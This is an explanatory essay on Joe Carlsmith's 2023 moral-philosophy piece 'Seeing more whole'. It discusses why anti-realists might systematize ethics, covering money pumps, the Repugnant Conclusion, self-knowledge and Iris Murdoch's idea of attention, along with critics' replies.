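# Joe Carlsmith's essay "Seeing more whole"

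## The essay and the question it answers

*Seeing more whole* is an essay in moral philosophy that Joe Carlsmith published in February 2023 on his website and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Carlsmith asks why people who believe there are no objective moral facts should still do moral philosophy. He answers that doing so is part of taking responsibility for one's life.

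Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and, according to Forethought's profile of him, worked on existential risk from advanced AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In late 2025 he left for the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude, and he explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). *Seeing more whole* predates the move and does not discuss AI.

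The Forum's copy of *Seeing more whole* was posted on 17 February 2023; the recommendation site upcarta gives 7 February, which appears to be an error. JP Addison curated the essay on the Forum at the end of March and praised it as a more sensible approach to ethics without moral facts than anything else Addison had read. In a tweet that upcarta reproduces, the writer David Chapman called it "an extraordinary essay on ethics", though he read it as exploring the failure of both realism and anti-realism, which is more than Carlsmith claims.

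### Why systematize?

Moral realists believe there are objective moral facts, which people try to discover through moral inquiry, and moral anti-realists believe there are none. Philosophers on both sides spend much of their time systematizing, which means looking for general principles that explain, unify and revise their judgments about particular cases. In a companion essay posted shortly before, *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* (2023), Carlsmith also calls this "curve-fitting", with judgments as the data points and the principle as the curve. A philosopher balances the simplicity of the curve against how closely it fits the points, and sometimes throws out a point as a bad reading. The goal is reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person has adjusted principles and judgments until they fit each other.

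This makes some sense for a realist, provided that moral judgments are evidence about the moral facts. The practice is harder to explain for an anti-realist. Some anti-realists reply that moral truth just is whatever they would believe in reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith finds this a strange kind of inquiry because nothing constrains it. If long reflection ended in the principle "maximize bricks", that principle would thereby be correct. Michael Zhao raises a related worry in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* (2024), that systematizing may have no justification if anti-realism is true. Carlsmith guesses that ethics, even as realists practise it, is a very general form of deciding what to do. That makes curve-fitting harder to explain, since people decide what to do all the time without it.

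His simplest example goes back to the philosopher Peter Singer. Each of these three claims is attractive on its own:

1. It is impermissible to let a nearby child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
2. It is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
3. There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

Claims 1 and 3 together entail that buying the suit is impermissible, which contradicts claim 2. A realist concludes that at least one of the three claims is false, because a real domain of facts cannot contain a contradiction, and tries to find out which. An anti-realist has no such domain to appeal to. One of Carlsmith's realist friends takes the problem very seriously but told him that he wouldn't if he were an anti-realist. The friend would just lose interest in the exercise and presumably buy the suit, without claiming to have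 found a moral difference between near and distant children.

An anti-realist could say "whatever" and do what seems reasonable in each case, without ever fitting a curve to those judgments. Carlsmith finds the obvious objections to this weaker than they look. One is that slaveholders could have defended themselves in the same way. That is damning if their policy (the overall pattern of choices they made or would make across situations) was wrong, but the anti-realist has not yet explained what it is for a policy to be wrong. Another objection is that such a policy has no short description, like an over-fitted curve in statistics. But statisticians prefer simple curves because they tend to be a better guide to the truth, and for the anti-realist there is no truth to be guided to. A third is that people sometimes have no intuition about a case. This isn't decisive either, because they usually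 have some intuition, and they can deal with the other cases when they arise.

The blogger Scott Alexander expressed the attitude in a review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He was responding to an argument in population ethics, which Carlsmith retells with a utopia and a great many barely happy lizards. Alexander compared the philosopher to a mugger who leaps out of the bushes with a proof, and wrote that if his own principles turned out to imply something horrible, he would "just not do that". In a follow-up, he conceded that he had been doing philosophy like everyone else. Carlsmith thinks Alexander is partly right. If anti-realism is right, no proof can oblige people to give up what they love, and a person who feels coerced by an argument they only half believe has some reason to protect themselves from it.

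Saying "whatever" does not make the three claims about the children and the suit compatible. Carlsmith restates them as a plan to blame people who let nearby children drown, not to blame people who buy suits, and to blame both groups or neither. Nobody can carry out that plan, however little they care about consistency.

This settles less than it may seem to. The person who shrugs and buys the suit has a consistent policy. They treat the two cases differently, and so live as though claim 3 were false, whether or not they admit it. Much of what philosophers want from systematizing also goes beyond strict consistency. They want similar cases to get similar treatment and preferences to be transitive: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has circular preferences, but doesn't contradict themselves the way someone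 would who both preferred A to B and did not prefer A to B. Carlsmith grants that a person can have this circular policy, choosing as described from each pair and doing something or other when all three are on offer. An anti-realist who objects to it therefore needs a reason beyond consistency.

### A preference for tidiness

One possible answer is that some people just like their values to be orderly. Carlsmith sees this view in the AI-safety researcher Nate Soares, who describes noticing that he both favours his friends and cares about impartiality, and says he is built to want to resolve such conflicts. On this account, systematizing is a matter of taste, and people who don't share the taste can do something else, such as collect stamps.

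Carlsmith objects to treating consistency as a matter of taste. Moral philosophers rightly treat it as a fixed limit on what anyone can hold, whereas a taste for consistency would be one value to weigh against others. The taste is irrelevant to strict contradictions, since a person who has decided both to buy a suit and not to buy it doesn't need to like order to see that one decision must be dropped. The taste is relevant to transitivity, but it may not weigh enough. If keeping one's preferences transitive means accepting a conclusion one finds appalling, or giving up the principle that it is good to help everyone without causing any other harm, it is hard to see why a liking for structure should be reason enough to do so.

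An anti-realist can answer that transitivity should be just one value among others, and that philosophers have been too strict about it. Carlsmith considers this reply and returns to his other complaint, that the wish for one's values to have a certain shape is too thin. It looks dry beside suffering, death and joy, or a decision to give away all one's money. This describes what moves him more than it refutes the reply. Someone who cares intensely about the shape of their values still has a reason to systematize, but that reason would do little to explain why anyone else should.

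### The money pump

The other candidate appeals to self-interest. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a dollar for any swap they prefer. If they start with A, a trader can offer them C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. They accept each trade because they prefer what they are offered to what they have. They end up with A again but three dollars poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

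Nobody needs moral facts to see that as bad. There are similar arguments for the other axioms of expected utility theory (the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms), which together require a person to choose as if they gave every outcome a number and sought the highest average. If the arguments work, coherence brings a benefit with no downside, and even the most carefree anti-realist should want it. Carlsmith writes that he used to like this line of thought a lot and now likes it less.

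Carlsmith's doubts began with conversations, some of them with himself, in which the person with circular preferences refuses to be money-pumped. Foreseeing the three trades, this person picks the option they would choose from all three, plans to get it, and sticks to the plan. Carlsmith's notes to the companion essay cite Arif Ahmed's 2017 defence of this strategy. Johan Gustafsson, in a book on money pumps, objects that it is irrational to keep a commitment once one's later preferences go against it. Carlsmith does not accept this objection, and it does seem too quick. In a well-known case from Derek Parfit, a traveller stranded in the desert survives by being able to keep a commitment, because a driver will rescue them only if they can be trusted to pay on reaching town, when paying no longer benefits them.

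The planner does worse when the options come as a surprise. Carlsmith, who argues for transitivity in his own dialogue, gives an example that makes the planner look silly. Offered chocolate or vanilla, the planner takes chocolate, then pays to switch to vanilla on hearing that there is also strawberry. The planner estimates the likely losses from such surprises, finds them small, and is unconcerned. The planner also has a counterexample, which Carlsmith heard from the philosopher Johann Frick. A woman prefers having a moderately happy child to having none, and prefers having none to having a very happy child who needs an expensive operation. But if she had the moderately happy child and the operation were available, she would feel obliged to pay for it, and would prefer to. She pays to become pregnant, learns that the operation exists and pays for that, then learns that the pregnancy has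 not yet begun and pays to avoid it. She has paid three times to end up where she started, yet it is not obvious that she made a mistake. A defender of transitivity can remove the circle in her preferences by treating "no operation, obligation broken" as a different outcome from "no operation available". But with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, a defender could remove any circle, and transitivity would no longer forbid anything.

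Strict money pumps, in which a person ends up exactly where they started but with less money and nothing learned, seem to be rare outside such dialogues. Carlsmith suggests that someone who wants money or influence might well gain more from an hour of practising public speaking than from an hour of repairing their views on population ethics.

I think the strongest part of Carlsmith's case is his answer to the natural objection that practice takes effort while coherence takes none.

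If the person holding A refuses to trade, they act against their preference for C over A. If they trade for C and stop, they act against their preference for B over C, and if they go on to B and stop there, they act against their preference for A over B. Each preference reflects something they cared about, so wherever they stop, they act against something that mattered to them. Carlsmith asks why anyone should do that for the sake of a dollar. Tossing a coin to decide where to stop makes the choice less arbitrary, but they still have to act against one of their preferences.

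A defender of the argument for coherence would like to promise more utility to anyone who becomes coherent, but a person with circular preferences has no utility function, so there is not yet any utility to increase. They could become any of several coherent people, all of whom would like the extra dollar, so wanting the dollar doesn't settle which one to become. Carlsmith sees the same gap when anti-realists divide a person into smaller agents who bargain with one another. He finds the picture useful, but a preference for A over B concerns only that choice and need not belong to a smaller agent that maximizes anything.

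Circular preferences are still uncomfortable, and Carlsmith thinks there are better arguments against them. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery gives an even chance of apples or pears, and another gives an even chance of oranges or grapes. If apples are matched with oranges and pears with grapes, the first lottery has the preferred prize in both pairs. If apples are matched with grapes and pears with oranges, the second does. Anyone who holds that a lottery is better when each of its equally likely prizes is preferred to the one it is matched with must therefore choose each lottery over the other, which is impossible. (Carlsmith added a note that his original wording of the principle was wrong, but that the example should still convey the idea.) However, someone determined to answer "whatever" can reject this principle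 too and pick either lottery.

Readers of the companion essay proposed other kinds of answers. One argued that anti-realists should do ethics because they might be wrong, and moral facts might exist. That gives a reason to anyone who is unsure, but it doesn't answer the person Carlsmith has in mind, who wants to know what ethics is for if there are no moral facts. Another reader pointed out that people who live together need shared rules, simple enough to remember and general enough to enforce. This explains rather well why a society would want fairly smooth curves, but it is less clear that it gives an individual a reason to fit one to their own life.

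### Carlsmith's own answer

In *Seeing more whole*, Carlsmith allows that the appeals to tidiness and to money may each have some role, and tries to describe what they miss. He first sets aside the large matter of getting ethics right, of seeing what is really going on in a factory farm or a concentration camp, which is often what feels most alive about ethics. He concedes that anti-realists have a harder time making sense of this. He offers no anti-realist account of moral error, though he expects one is available in many cases.

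He instead defends a kind of responsibility, which he describes as knowing what you are doing and "looking out of your own eyes". It has three parts. Moral philosophy helps people understand what it is possible to be and to do, since some sets of commitments are impossible for anyone to have. It also helps them understand what they are and what they are doing, which is hard to tell from their individual choices. Finally, it is a way of choosing what to be, rather than carrying on with whatever their upbringing and circumstances happened to produce.

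Carlsmith admits that this, too, rests at some point on a brute motivation, and that argument can't reach a person who says "whatever" to everything. A critic could reply that he has brought back the bare preference under a better description. That reply has some merit, since he objected to the preference for tidiness partly because it was thin, and he offers instead a fuller account of what a person might want from moral philosophy, which is to understand the one life they have and to have chosen it.

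## Knowing what is possible and knowing yourself

Carlsmith's main example of something nobody can be comes from the argument about a utopia and a great many lizards that Scott Alexander declined to follow. The argument belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people or animals exist. Derek Parfit discovered the original, and Carlsmith uses a version that the philosopher Michael Huemer set out in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008).

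### Utopia and the lizards

Suppose numbers can measure how well a life goes, and a life below zero is not worth living. Utopia, or world A, has 100 inhabitants. Carlsmith doesn't say how happy they are at first, so I will assume they are at 90. World A+ has the same people, now at 100, and a million lizards in a distant part of the galaxy whose lives are barely worth living, at 1. In world Z, everybody is at 2.

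| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 Utopians at 90 | 9,000 | 90 |
| A+ | The same Utopians at 100, and a million lizards at 1 | 1,010,000 | about 1.01 |
| Z | The same Utopians and lizards, all at 2 | 2,000,200 | 2 |

The total for A+ appears as 100,010,000 in a footnote to *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, which is a misprint.

A+ is better than A by Benign Addition, the principle that a world improves if everyone in it becomes better off and some new lives worth living are added. Someone can accept this without being glad that the lizards exist, because the gain to the Utopians is enough as long as the lizards' existence isn't bad. Z is better than A+ by Non-anti-egalitarianism, the principle that if two worlds have the same population, the one with higher total welfare, higher average welfare and a more equal distribution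 is better. The name reflects the thought that only an opponent of equality would object. By transitivity, Z is then better than A. With enough lizards, the same reasoning applies to any finite Utopia, and Parfit named the result the Repugnant Conclusion.

Huemer accepts the result and distrusts the intuition against it, partly because people comparing the worlds tend to imagine living in each, and partly because they can't picture a very large number. Carlsmith uses the same principles for a more modest purpose. He imagines asking someone a question a day. On Monday they say they prefer A+ to A, and on Tuesday that they prefer Z to A+. On Wednesday they say that of course they prefer Utopia (A) to the lizards (Z). On Thursday they say they don't have circular preferences, because that would be crazy. Their listeners like every answer, but the four can't all be true of one person, because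 the first three preferences form a circle. Anyone who has those three is wrong about themselves on Thursday.

The circle by itself is still a possible policy. The contradiction comes only with Thursday's answer. If the person gives up any one of the four, the other three can be true of them.

Declining to compare A with A+ removes the circle but does not satisfy Transitivity. Someone who prefers A to Z and Z to A+ must, by Transitivity, prefer A to A+. They would then rather have the Utopians at 90 than at 100 if that keeps the distant lizards from existing. Alexander suggested calling it neutral or slightly bad to create people whose lives are good but below average. Carlsmith answers in a note that if it is slightly bad, creating enough of these people is worse than creating someone whose life is not worth living. If it is neutral, the Utopians' gain still makes A+ better than A. A view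 that depends on the average would also require people to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whether to have a child.

People who think the trouble comes from creating new beings can apply the argument to a single life. The first step takes a wonderful hundred-year life, improves every moment of it, and adds a billion years of mildly pleasant napping. The second step makes the napping slightly better but removes nearly everything the person loved in the first hundred years. Total and average welfare both rise, because the original century is only about one ten-millionth of the whole. The second step is less convincing here, since Carlsmith says he doesn't care about equality between the moments of his own life and may even prefer inequality.

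Nobody is planning a lizard farm, so a person could reasonably ask why this matters. Carlsmith replies that a false belief about one's own policy does the same harm as any other false belief. Suppose the person from the four days example later hears someone argue that a vast number of people could live in the future and that their lives matter a great deal. They notice a resemblance to the lizard argument and dismiss the whole subject, because they think their own policy has no such uncomfortable implications. But they don't actually follow that policy, and neither do the people they persuade. The mistake matters for people who argue about these things, but does very little harm to someone who never thinks of the lizards again.

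People may seem to hold inconsistent moral views all the time. Michael Zhao gives an example in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* A student of Jean-Paul Sartre's had a duty to join the resistance and an equally strong duty to stay at home with his mother, and might have judged both that he should go and that he should not. He could have kept making both judgments for years, but he could not have both gone and stayed, and that is the kind of impossibility Carlsmith means. A person can likewise give, and even believe, all four answers about the lizards, although no way of choosing would make them all true.

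To take this in, Carlsmith has a practice of imagining the parts of himself that care about Benign Addition, Non-anti-egalitarianism, Transitivity and Utopia sitting down with him at one table and looking at A, A+ and Z together. They don't have to decide which principle to drop, only notice that they won't get everything they wanted. He used to feel pulled in one direction or another, and now feels a quiet sadness about something that is neither up to him nor philosophy's fault. The exercise also let him notice that he liked Non-anti-egalitarianism less than before, and that none of the principles seemed obvious any longer. He feels freer for knowing that he can't have them all. This is one person's experience, and others may just feel stuck. But the exercise separates learning that something has to go from learning what should go, which philosophers often treat as the same thing.

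### Does the case assume too much?

Violet Hour, a reader who replied to *Seeing more whole* on the EA Forum, worries that this kind of theorizing can narrow people's sense of what they might be. Violet Hour accepts that nobody can consistently endorse incompatible principles, but points out that a person has to endorse the principles first. On this view, people can choose between particular worlds however they like. Formal results in population ethics, such as an impossibility theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, assume well-defined levels of welfare, and Violet Hour sees no commitment to that sort of overall, impartial ranking in their own principles. Some societies are plainly happier than others, but it doesn't follow that every pair of worlds can be compared in a single ranking. Violet Hour also thinks that Z is obviously worse than A+, and so would have said no on Tuesday.

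Huemer concedes part of this, calling it a nontrivial assumption that we can compare the overall value of worlds. Peter Geach held that a thing can be, for example, a good pen, but not simply good, and Judith Jarvis Thomson held that everything good is good in some particular way. Huemer doesn't try to refute them. He says only that the question of which world is better seems to make sense.

The four-day conversation survives the objection, as Violet Hour more or less grants. Its questions are about preferences between worlds, and three such preferences can form a circle whether or not welfare has a scale. But there is less reason to say yes on Tuesday. The case for preferring Z to A+ rests on the totals and averages in the table, and those mean little to someone who doubts that a Utopian's life is a hundred times, or any other number of times, as good as a lizard's. Carlsmith himself says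 the argument needs assumptions about lizard welfare. So a philosopher listing the available positions should include rejecting the scale. Someone who takes that position has still learned something about what they can be, though not what Huemer would have wanted them to learn.

### Seeing yourself whole

Many policies remain after the impossible ones are ruled out, and people can find it hard to know which one is theirs. Someone who does whatever seems best each time can describe any single choice, but may have no idea whom their choices help overall, whom they neglect, or why. To know this is, in Carlsmith's terms, to see yourself whole. He doubts that anyone can do it fully, because people respond to incentives and pressures they can't track, and their values are complicated even without those influences. He also insists that it doesn't mean simplifying yourself. Someone who plays down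 how much they favour their friends, because "impartial" is easier to say, has a simpler but less accurate picture of themselves.

Adopting a tidy theory isn't enough either. Total utilitarians, who want the sum of welfare to be as high as possible, can say briefly what they are for, but Carlsmith thinks many of them have a false picture of themselves. He adds that those who are bad at applying the theory won't be a force for total welfare anyway.

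Carlsmith has a different complaint about people who give up such theories for something vaguer. One friend used to be closer to total utilitarianism but mellowed, partly because of infinite ethics, where sums of welfare can stop making sense because there are infinitely many lives to add up. The friend now holds the "it's a big mess" view. Carlsmith likes a good deal about this view, because it lets the friend give weight to things he used to suppress and makes him less likely to follow a principle to a terrible conclusion. Carlsmith thinks people often appeal to moral uncertainty for the same reason, without using any method for weighing moral theories against each other.

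The friend loses self-knowledge. If you ask a total utilitarian whether their view implies something awful, they will tell you plainly that it does. Someone who says only that their values are messy hasn't said enough for anyone, including themselves, to work out what those values imply. Carlsmith remarks that politicians on the campaign trail are vague for a reason. The problem is worse for people who never look for a pattern in their choices. If they don't know what they are fighting for, they can't knowingly endorse, reject or change it.

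This is a complaint about vagueness, and it doesn't apply to every view with many values. W. D. Ross, whom Zhao takes as a model pluralist, recognized many separate kinds of duty and did not try to derive them from anything deeper. Someone who knows they live by a list like Ross's, and roughly how they choose when two duties conflict, knows themselves better than a utilitarian who keeps making exceptions.

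A pluralist might answer that they do know what they follow, namely common sense, and that it has a better record than philosophers' theories. Carlsmith agrees that common sense is very often wise, and he counts the fact that it survived a process of selection as evidence of that. But some group of people or some such process put it into everyone's heads, along with their sense of which conclusions are too extreme to consider. The pluralist can't tell whether they would approve of common sense until they see clearly what it favours.

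They may not learn very much by looking. Zhao cites psychology research suggesting that people make most everyday moral judgments through a fast, unconscious process that responds to many features at once and is very hard to put into words. Most people think it would be wrong to push one person to his death from a footbridge to save five others from a runaway trolley. Philosophers have proposed several rules to explain this judgment, including rules against using people as means, starting a harm, and physical assault, but they have not settled on any of them. If specialists can't agree on what explains one judgment, an individual can hardly expect to explain all of their own. A partial answer can still be surprising. Zhao also mentions that people tend to call a policy safe when they hear that it has a 90% chance of success, and risky when they hear that it has a 10% chance of failure. Anyone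 who notices themselves doing this has learned something about their judgments without having a theory of them.

A person can also have a clear but false picture of themselves. Carlsmith imagines a slave owner who believes that he treats all men equally and writes a document about it that helps to found a country. His belief implies that he treats Socrates, who is a man, equally, but Socrates is his slave. Treating all men equally is possible, unlike the four lizard answers, but this man doesn't do it. EJT, another reader on the Forum, passed on a related observation by the philosopher Charles Mills about the American Declaration of Independence, in which the phrase "merciless Indian Savages" comes about 900 words after the statement that all men are created equal.

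According to Carlsmith, the man has learned that he was wrong about himself, but not yet that he should free Socrates. He could discover his mistake because he had committed himself to a general principle. Carlsmith gives him credit for that, and thinks arguments about drowning children often work the same way. But the man could also correct his self-image by crossing out the word "all" and keeping his slaves. Someone who clearly sees that they favour their own kind, and approves, has all the self-knowledge this example calls for, so slavery must be wrong for some reason other than slaveholders misdescribing themselves.

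Violet Hour, who defends some degree of messy pluralism, also doubts that utilitarians know themselves any better than pluralists do. Utilitarians say they are for total utility, but it is unclear how to turn an experience into a number, or what makes one conversion right and another wrong. In infinite cases, they look for ways to avoid saying that two worlds are equally good when one seems plainly better. Violet Hour concludes that something less definite than the theory must be motivating them, and that "total utility" is their placeholder for it. An honest pluralist, by contrast, can see that they want to relieve suffering and face up to the scale of the world, and that they do not yet fully understand themselves.

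A reader called JBentham replied on behalf of utilitarians that they should act as if the world were finite, and that they care about improving conscious experiences rather than about an abstract number. This is a fair account of what motivates them, but it doesn't explain how to compare one experience with another. Violet Hour is right that a person can hide as much behind the name of a quantity as behind a list of values. Still, a utilitarian who accepts the numbers in the table has to choose Z, and anyone can know that in advance. Wanting to relieve suffering and face up to the scale of the world doesn't determine how to choose among A, A+ and Z.

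Violet Hour and Carlsmith disagree less than it seems. Carlsmith doesn't want anyone to trade complicated values for simple ones, and Violet Hour agrees that people should look at all their choices and principles together and ask what is going on, especially when they find a tension between them.

### Wholeness as a personal wish

In *The Act Itself* (1995), Jonathan Bennett gave a similar reason for looking for general principles. He also didn't rely on moral facts, but still wanted rather general principles to guide him. He attributed this to "my wish to be whole and interconnected in my person", so that he could understand some of his attitudes as parts or results of more general ones.

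Some of the resemblance to Carlsmith is only in the wording. Bennett wants his attitudes to fit together, and if they don't, he has a reason to change them. Carlsmith wants to know whether attitudes fit together, so by his standard a person who looks carefully and finds that theirs don't has succeeded. Zhao pairs Bennett's remark with Friedrich Nietzsche's that "the will to a system is a lack of integrity". That is a fair criticism of people who adjust their attitudes to make them fit, which Carlsmith also warns against, but it is less fair to people who only want to find out what their attitudes are.

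Zhao treats Bennett's wish as a defence of revisionary moral theory, in which philosophers overturn many ordinary judgments for the sake of consistency, simplicity and depth. Zhao thinks the defence fails. Someone who likes simple theories may become a utilitarian and condemn people who refuse to kill one person to save five. But someone who calls an act wrong is making a claim about what everyone has reason to do and when people deserve blame. Zhao finds it strange to base such a claim on a preference that can't be justified to the people being blamed. Similarly, if everyone else in a group wants to go to the park together, it would be wrong for one person to insist that they all watch a film.

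Zhao does not discuss Carlsmith, and much of what Carlsmith wants from moral philosophy is unaffected by this objection. People don't need a preference for simplicity to discover that the four lizard answers can't all be true, or that they don't treat Socrates as an equal. Zhao also lets anti-realists look for connections between their judgments, and revise some of them where the inconsistencies become unwieldy or where the judgments depend on distinctions they don't endorse on reflection. Carlsmith's slaveholder could make a lot of progress this way.

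The objection also doesn't seem to apply to someone who lets a general principle change only their own conduct. If a woman finds no difference she accepts between near and distant children, and gives away the money for her suit, she makes no claim on other people who buy suits. She is like someone who goes to watch the film alone. But a policy for one's own conduct can also affect other people. Someone who would push the man off the footbridge, and would blame nobody for refusing to, is still acting on a preference that the man does not share. Zhao takes the principle behind the park example from the philosopher David Enoch, and it covers decisions that affect other people as well as judgments about them. A policy can also include blame, as it does when Carlsmith restates the drowning-child case as a plan about whom to blame. An anti-realist who revises that part of their policy needs a better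 justification to give the people they start blaming than "I wanted to see myself whole."

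## Attention, and choosing what to care about

Carlsmith's third reason for doing moral philosophy is that people can use it to choose what to be. He thinks this is the trickiest part of his answer and admits he doesn't fully understand it. Logic can show people which policies are impossible, and psychology can help them find out which policy they have, but neither seems to cover the active side of ethics, in which someone decides to change.

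### The dog and the pig

In his main example, a diner is eating pork chops when a friend describes a man who keeps his dog for months in a metal crate too small for it to roll over in. The man beats the dog regularly, and in a few years he will stun it, slit its throat and eat it, which is legal and normal where he lives. The story horrifies the diner, who wants to help. Then the diner remembers that giant farms in their own country treat pigs in much the same way, or worse, and that pigs are probably about as conscious as dogs.

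Imagining the pig might produce the same horror in the diner. If so, the diner has learned something about what they care about, and now sees the pork chop differently. Carlsmith spends more time on a diner who thinks about the pig and feels little.

This diner could say "whatever" and go on eating. But suppose they want to know why the two animals affect them differently. They guess that they respond to soft fur, and test this by imagining a hippo in the crate. The hippo upsets them too, so fur can't be the explanation. After more tests, they find a theory that fits well: they respond to the animals their culture thinks it important to treat well. The culture's preferences turn out to depend on accidents of farming, zoos, domestication and cuteness.

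The diner's coldness towards pigs and horror at the dog both come from a culture that favours some animals over others. A realist might dismiss the coldness as a bias because the moral facts played no part in which animals the culture came to favour, but the same argument would count against the horror. It may even count against every moral reaction anyone has. In *The despair of normative realism bot*, Carlsmith describes the realism he has in mind as a belief in facts over and above the natural world, and compares that separate realm to a sealed envelope. Human minds belong to the natural world, so it is hard to see how they could look inside.

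*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* presents a realist reply that compares ethics to mathematics. A purely causal account of competent people's mathematical beliefs would leave out their grasp of good reasons for those beliefs, and the same may be true in ethics. Carlsmith teases realists for "muttering about math" at this point, which doesn't refute them. But they would still have to explain why the diner grasps moral reasons about dogs but not about pigs.

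An anti-realist can't use the argument, at least in this form. Guy Kahane points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) that people who try to undermine moral beliefs by citing their evolutionary origins presuppose objective moral truth. If there are no moral facts, a reaction can't be faulty for failing to track them, whether its origins are evolutionary or cultural. Carlsmith complains that his fellow anti-realists are too quick to call a reaction "biased" or "arbitrary", as though they were realists. Every reaction has some origin, so knowing what it is doesn't show that the person should give the reaction up. If anything, the diner's theory supports eating the pork chop, because the rule that best fits their reactions is "I care about the animals my culture treats as important", and someone who follows that rule keeps eating.

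The diner still learns from the theory that they would probably have gone along with brutalizing dogs if they had grown up among people who did it. Carlsmith compares them to a soldier who finds out what the general would do with victory. They may start to wonder how they would behave in a culture that brutalized some group of human beings, and why people call each other animals during genocides. Many people would dislike what they learned. But that dislike has a history too, and the diner has to decide how much weight to give it.

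### Looking again

The diner can go back to the animals instead of studying their own reactions. Carlsmith calls this "looking again," meaning renewed, receptive attention that can change the person who looks. The diner can ask what they were recoiling from with the dog. They might also sit on the hard concrete next to the pig's crate, or get into a crate themselves and try chewing on a metal bar.

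Empathy may be part of this, but Carlsmith thinks people can also look again at paintings, forests and stars, which have no feelings to share, and at wars and envy. He accepts "becoming better informed" as a description but thinks it misses something, since a person can learn the dimensions of every crate in the country without changing at all. He also distinguishes looking again from trying out stimuli to see which motivate you, because that only tells you what you already care about. Someone who looks again gives the thing more influence over who they become, which Carlsmith finds a little scary.

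In a note, Carlsmith credits part of the idea to a story in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) by Iris Murdoch, the British philosopher and novelist. A mother, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, undignified and tiresomely juvenile, but behaves well towards her. Then M admits to herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and says, "Let me look again." Gradually she comes to see D as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch lets the reader suppose that D has moved away or died, so that D's behaviour can't explain the change and M has no chance to act on it. M has done something morally important, although nobody could have watched her do it.

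Murdoch borrowed the word "attention" from the French philosopher Simone Weil, and used it for "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". According to Lawrence Blum's 2022 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Iris Murdoch*, Weil meant something more passive, in which a person empties themselves and waits for a truth to arrive, and the ultimate object of their attention is God. Murdoch left God out and made attention more of an effort. Carlsmith mentions Weil, and the willingness to receive he describes resembles her waiting, but getting into a crate is more like M's deliberate attempt to correct herself.

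He also relates looking again to what the Jewish theologian Martin Buber called encounter. In *I and Thou* (1923), Buber contrasted treating something as an object to use or describe with meeting it as a "You", which he thought possible even with a tree. Murdoch resisted Buber's view and defended the idea that the attentive person stands apart from what they attend to. In her example, M can attend to D even when D is dead. Carlsmith doesn't discuss this disagreement, but he is nearer to Buber when he writes that the person who looks is also "being seen; being touched; being made".

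The diner's problem differs a little from M's. Murdoch mostly blames the ego, with its fantasies and resentments, when people fail to see each other. Blum criticizes her in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for neglecting stereotypes that people absorb from their society, often without noticing. M's snobbery comes partly from such stereotypes, and the diner's coldness comes entirely from them. The diner has no grudge against pigs to set aside, so it is less obvious what would make them see pigs differently on a second look.

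### Better, or only different?

Murdoch was a realist who thought moral qualities are there to be seen, so she can say that M now sees D better. Carlsmith's anti-realist can't say this so easily. Carlsmith admits that looking again pulls him towards realism, and says only that he expects anti-realists to find some way of understanding it.

A closer look can correct a factual mistake, such as the belief that pigs barely notice confinement, and that kind of improvement needs no moral facts. But this diner already believed that pigs are about as conscious as dogs. The change Carlsmith has in mind is closer to what *Iris Murdoch on Moral Vision* describes as "seeing as", for example seeing someone as a human being. This involves the viewer's values, so two people who agreed on every fact about the pig could still see it differently.

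The diner's later approval wouldn't show that the second look was better either. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who learns that the novel would do this to them too might well call it brainwashing, but after reading it they would say that it had opened their eyes.

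Paul Katsafanas offers some help in *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego* (2024), though he is writing about Murdoch, not anti-realism. Murdoch associates better moral vision with attention, unselfishness, a deeper grasp of concepts, and love. Katsafanas argues that all four together don't guarantee it. For example, a woman who reads websites praising submissive wives might become more attentive, selfless and loving towards her husband, and think hard about what a wife is, yet see her situation less clearly. He concludes that there are better and worse ways of seeing but no single best one, and that people recognize an improvement by comparing one view with another.

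An anti-realist can make comparisons like that. M can see that jealousy shaped her earlier view of D, and the diner can see that they only glanced at the pig the first time. But the woman who admires submissive wives also thinks her new view is an improvement, and Katsafanas needs some standard to say that she is wrong. Anti-realists can judge the second look better by standards they already hold, such as honesty and patience. This is enough to guide someone who shares those standards, but it is less than Murdoch claimed for M.

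### Choosing what you value

Suppose that the diner, having looked again, suspects that what they mind about the dog is its suffering, and sees that the pig suffers just as much. Either they care about both animals or they care only about the dog. Their feelings may have changed along the way, which would make the answer easy. Carlsmith considers the harder case, in which their heart stays cold. Even then, he won't say that they care only about the dog, because they haven't yet decided what to do with the pork chop. His reasoning has roughly these steps:

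1. What a person values consists partly in what moves them to act.
2. From the person's own point of view, this is unsettled until they choose.
3. So by choosing, a person partly settles what they value.

If the diner puts down the pork chop because of the pig's suffering, then something in them could already be moved by that suffering. Carlsmith thinks it deserves the name "care", however strongly or weakly they feel it. He argues similarly about distance. He wants to say that suffering matters no less for being far away, but a realist can point out that he feels more strongly for people nearby. If there are no moral facts to correct him, the realist asks, why not accept that he cares less about distant people? Carlsmith replies that the pressure to change can come from himself. If he really treats near and distant people equally, and does so because the treatment is equal, then he cares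 about them equally.

This fits the way people ordinarily talk about care. A nurse who gets up at four in the morning to turn a patient still cares about the patient, even if too tired to feel anything. By that standard, very few people could be said to care about distant strangers.

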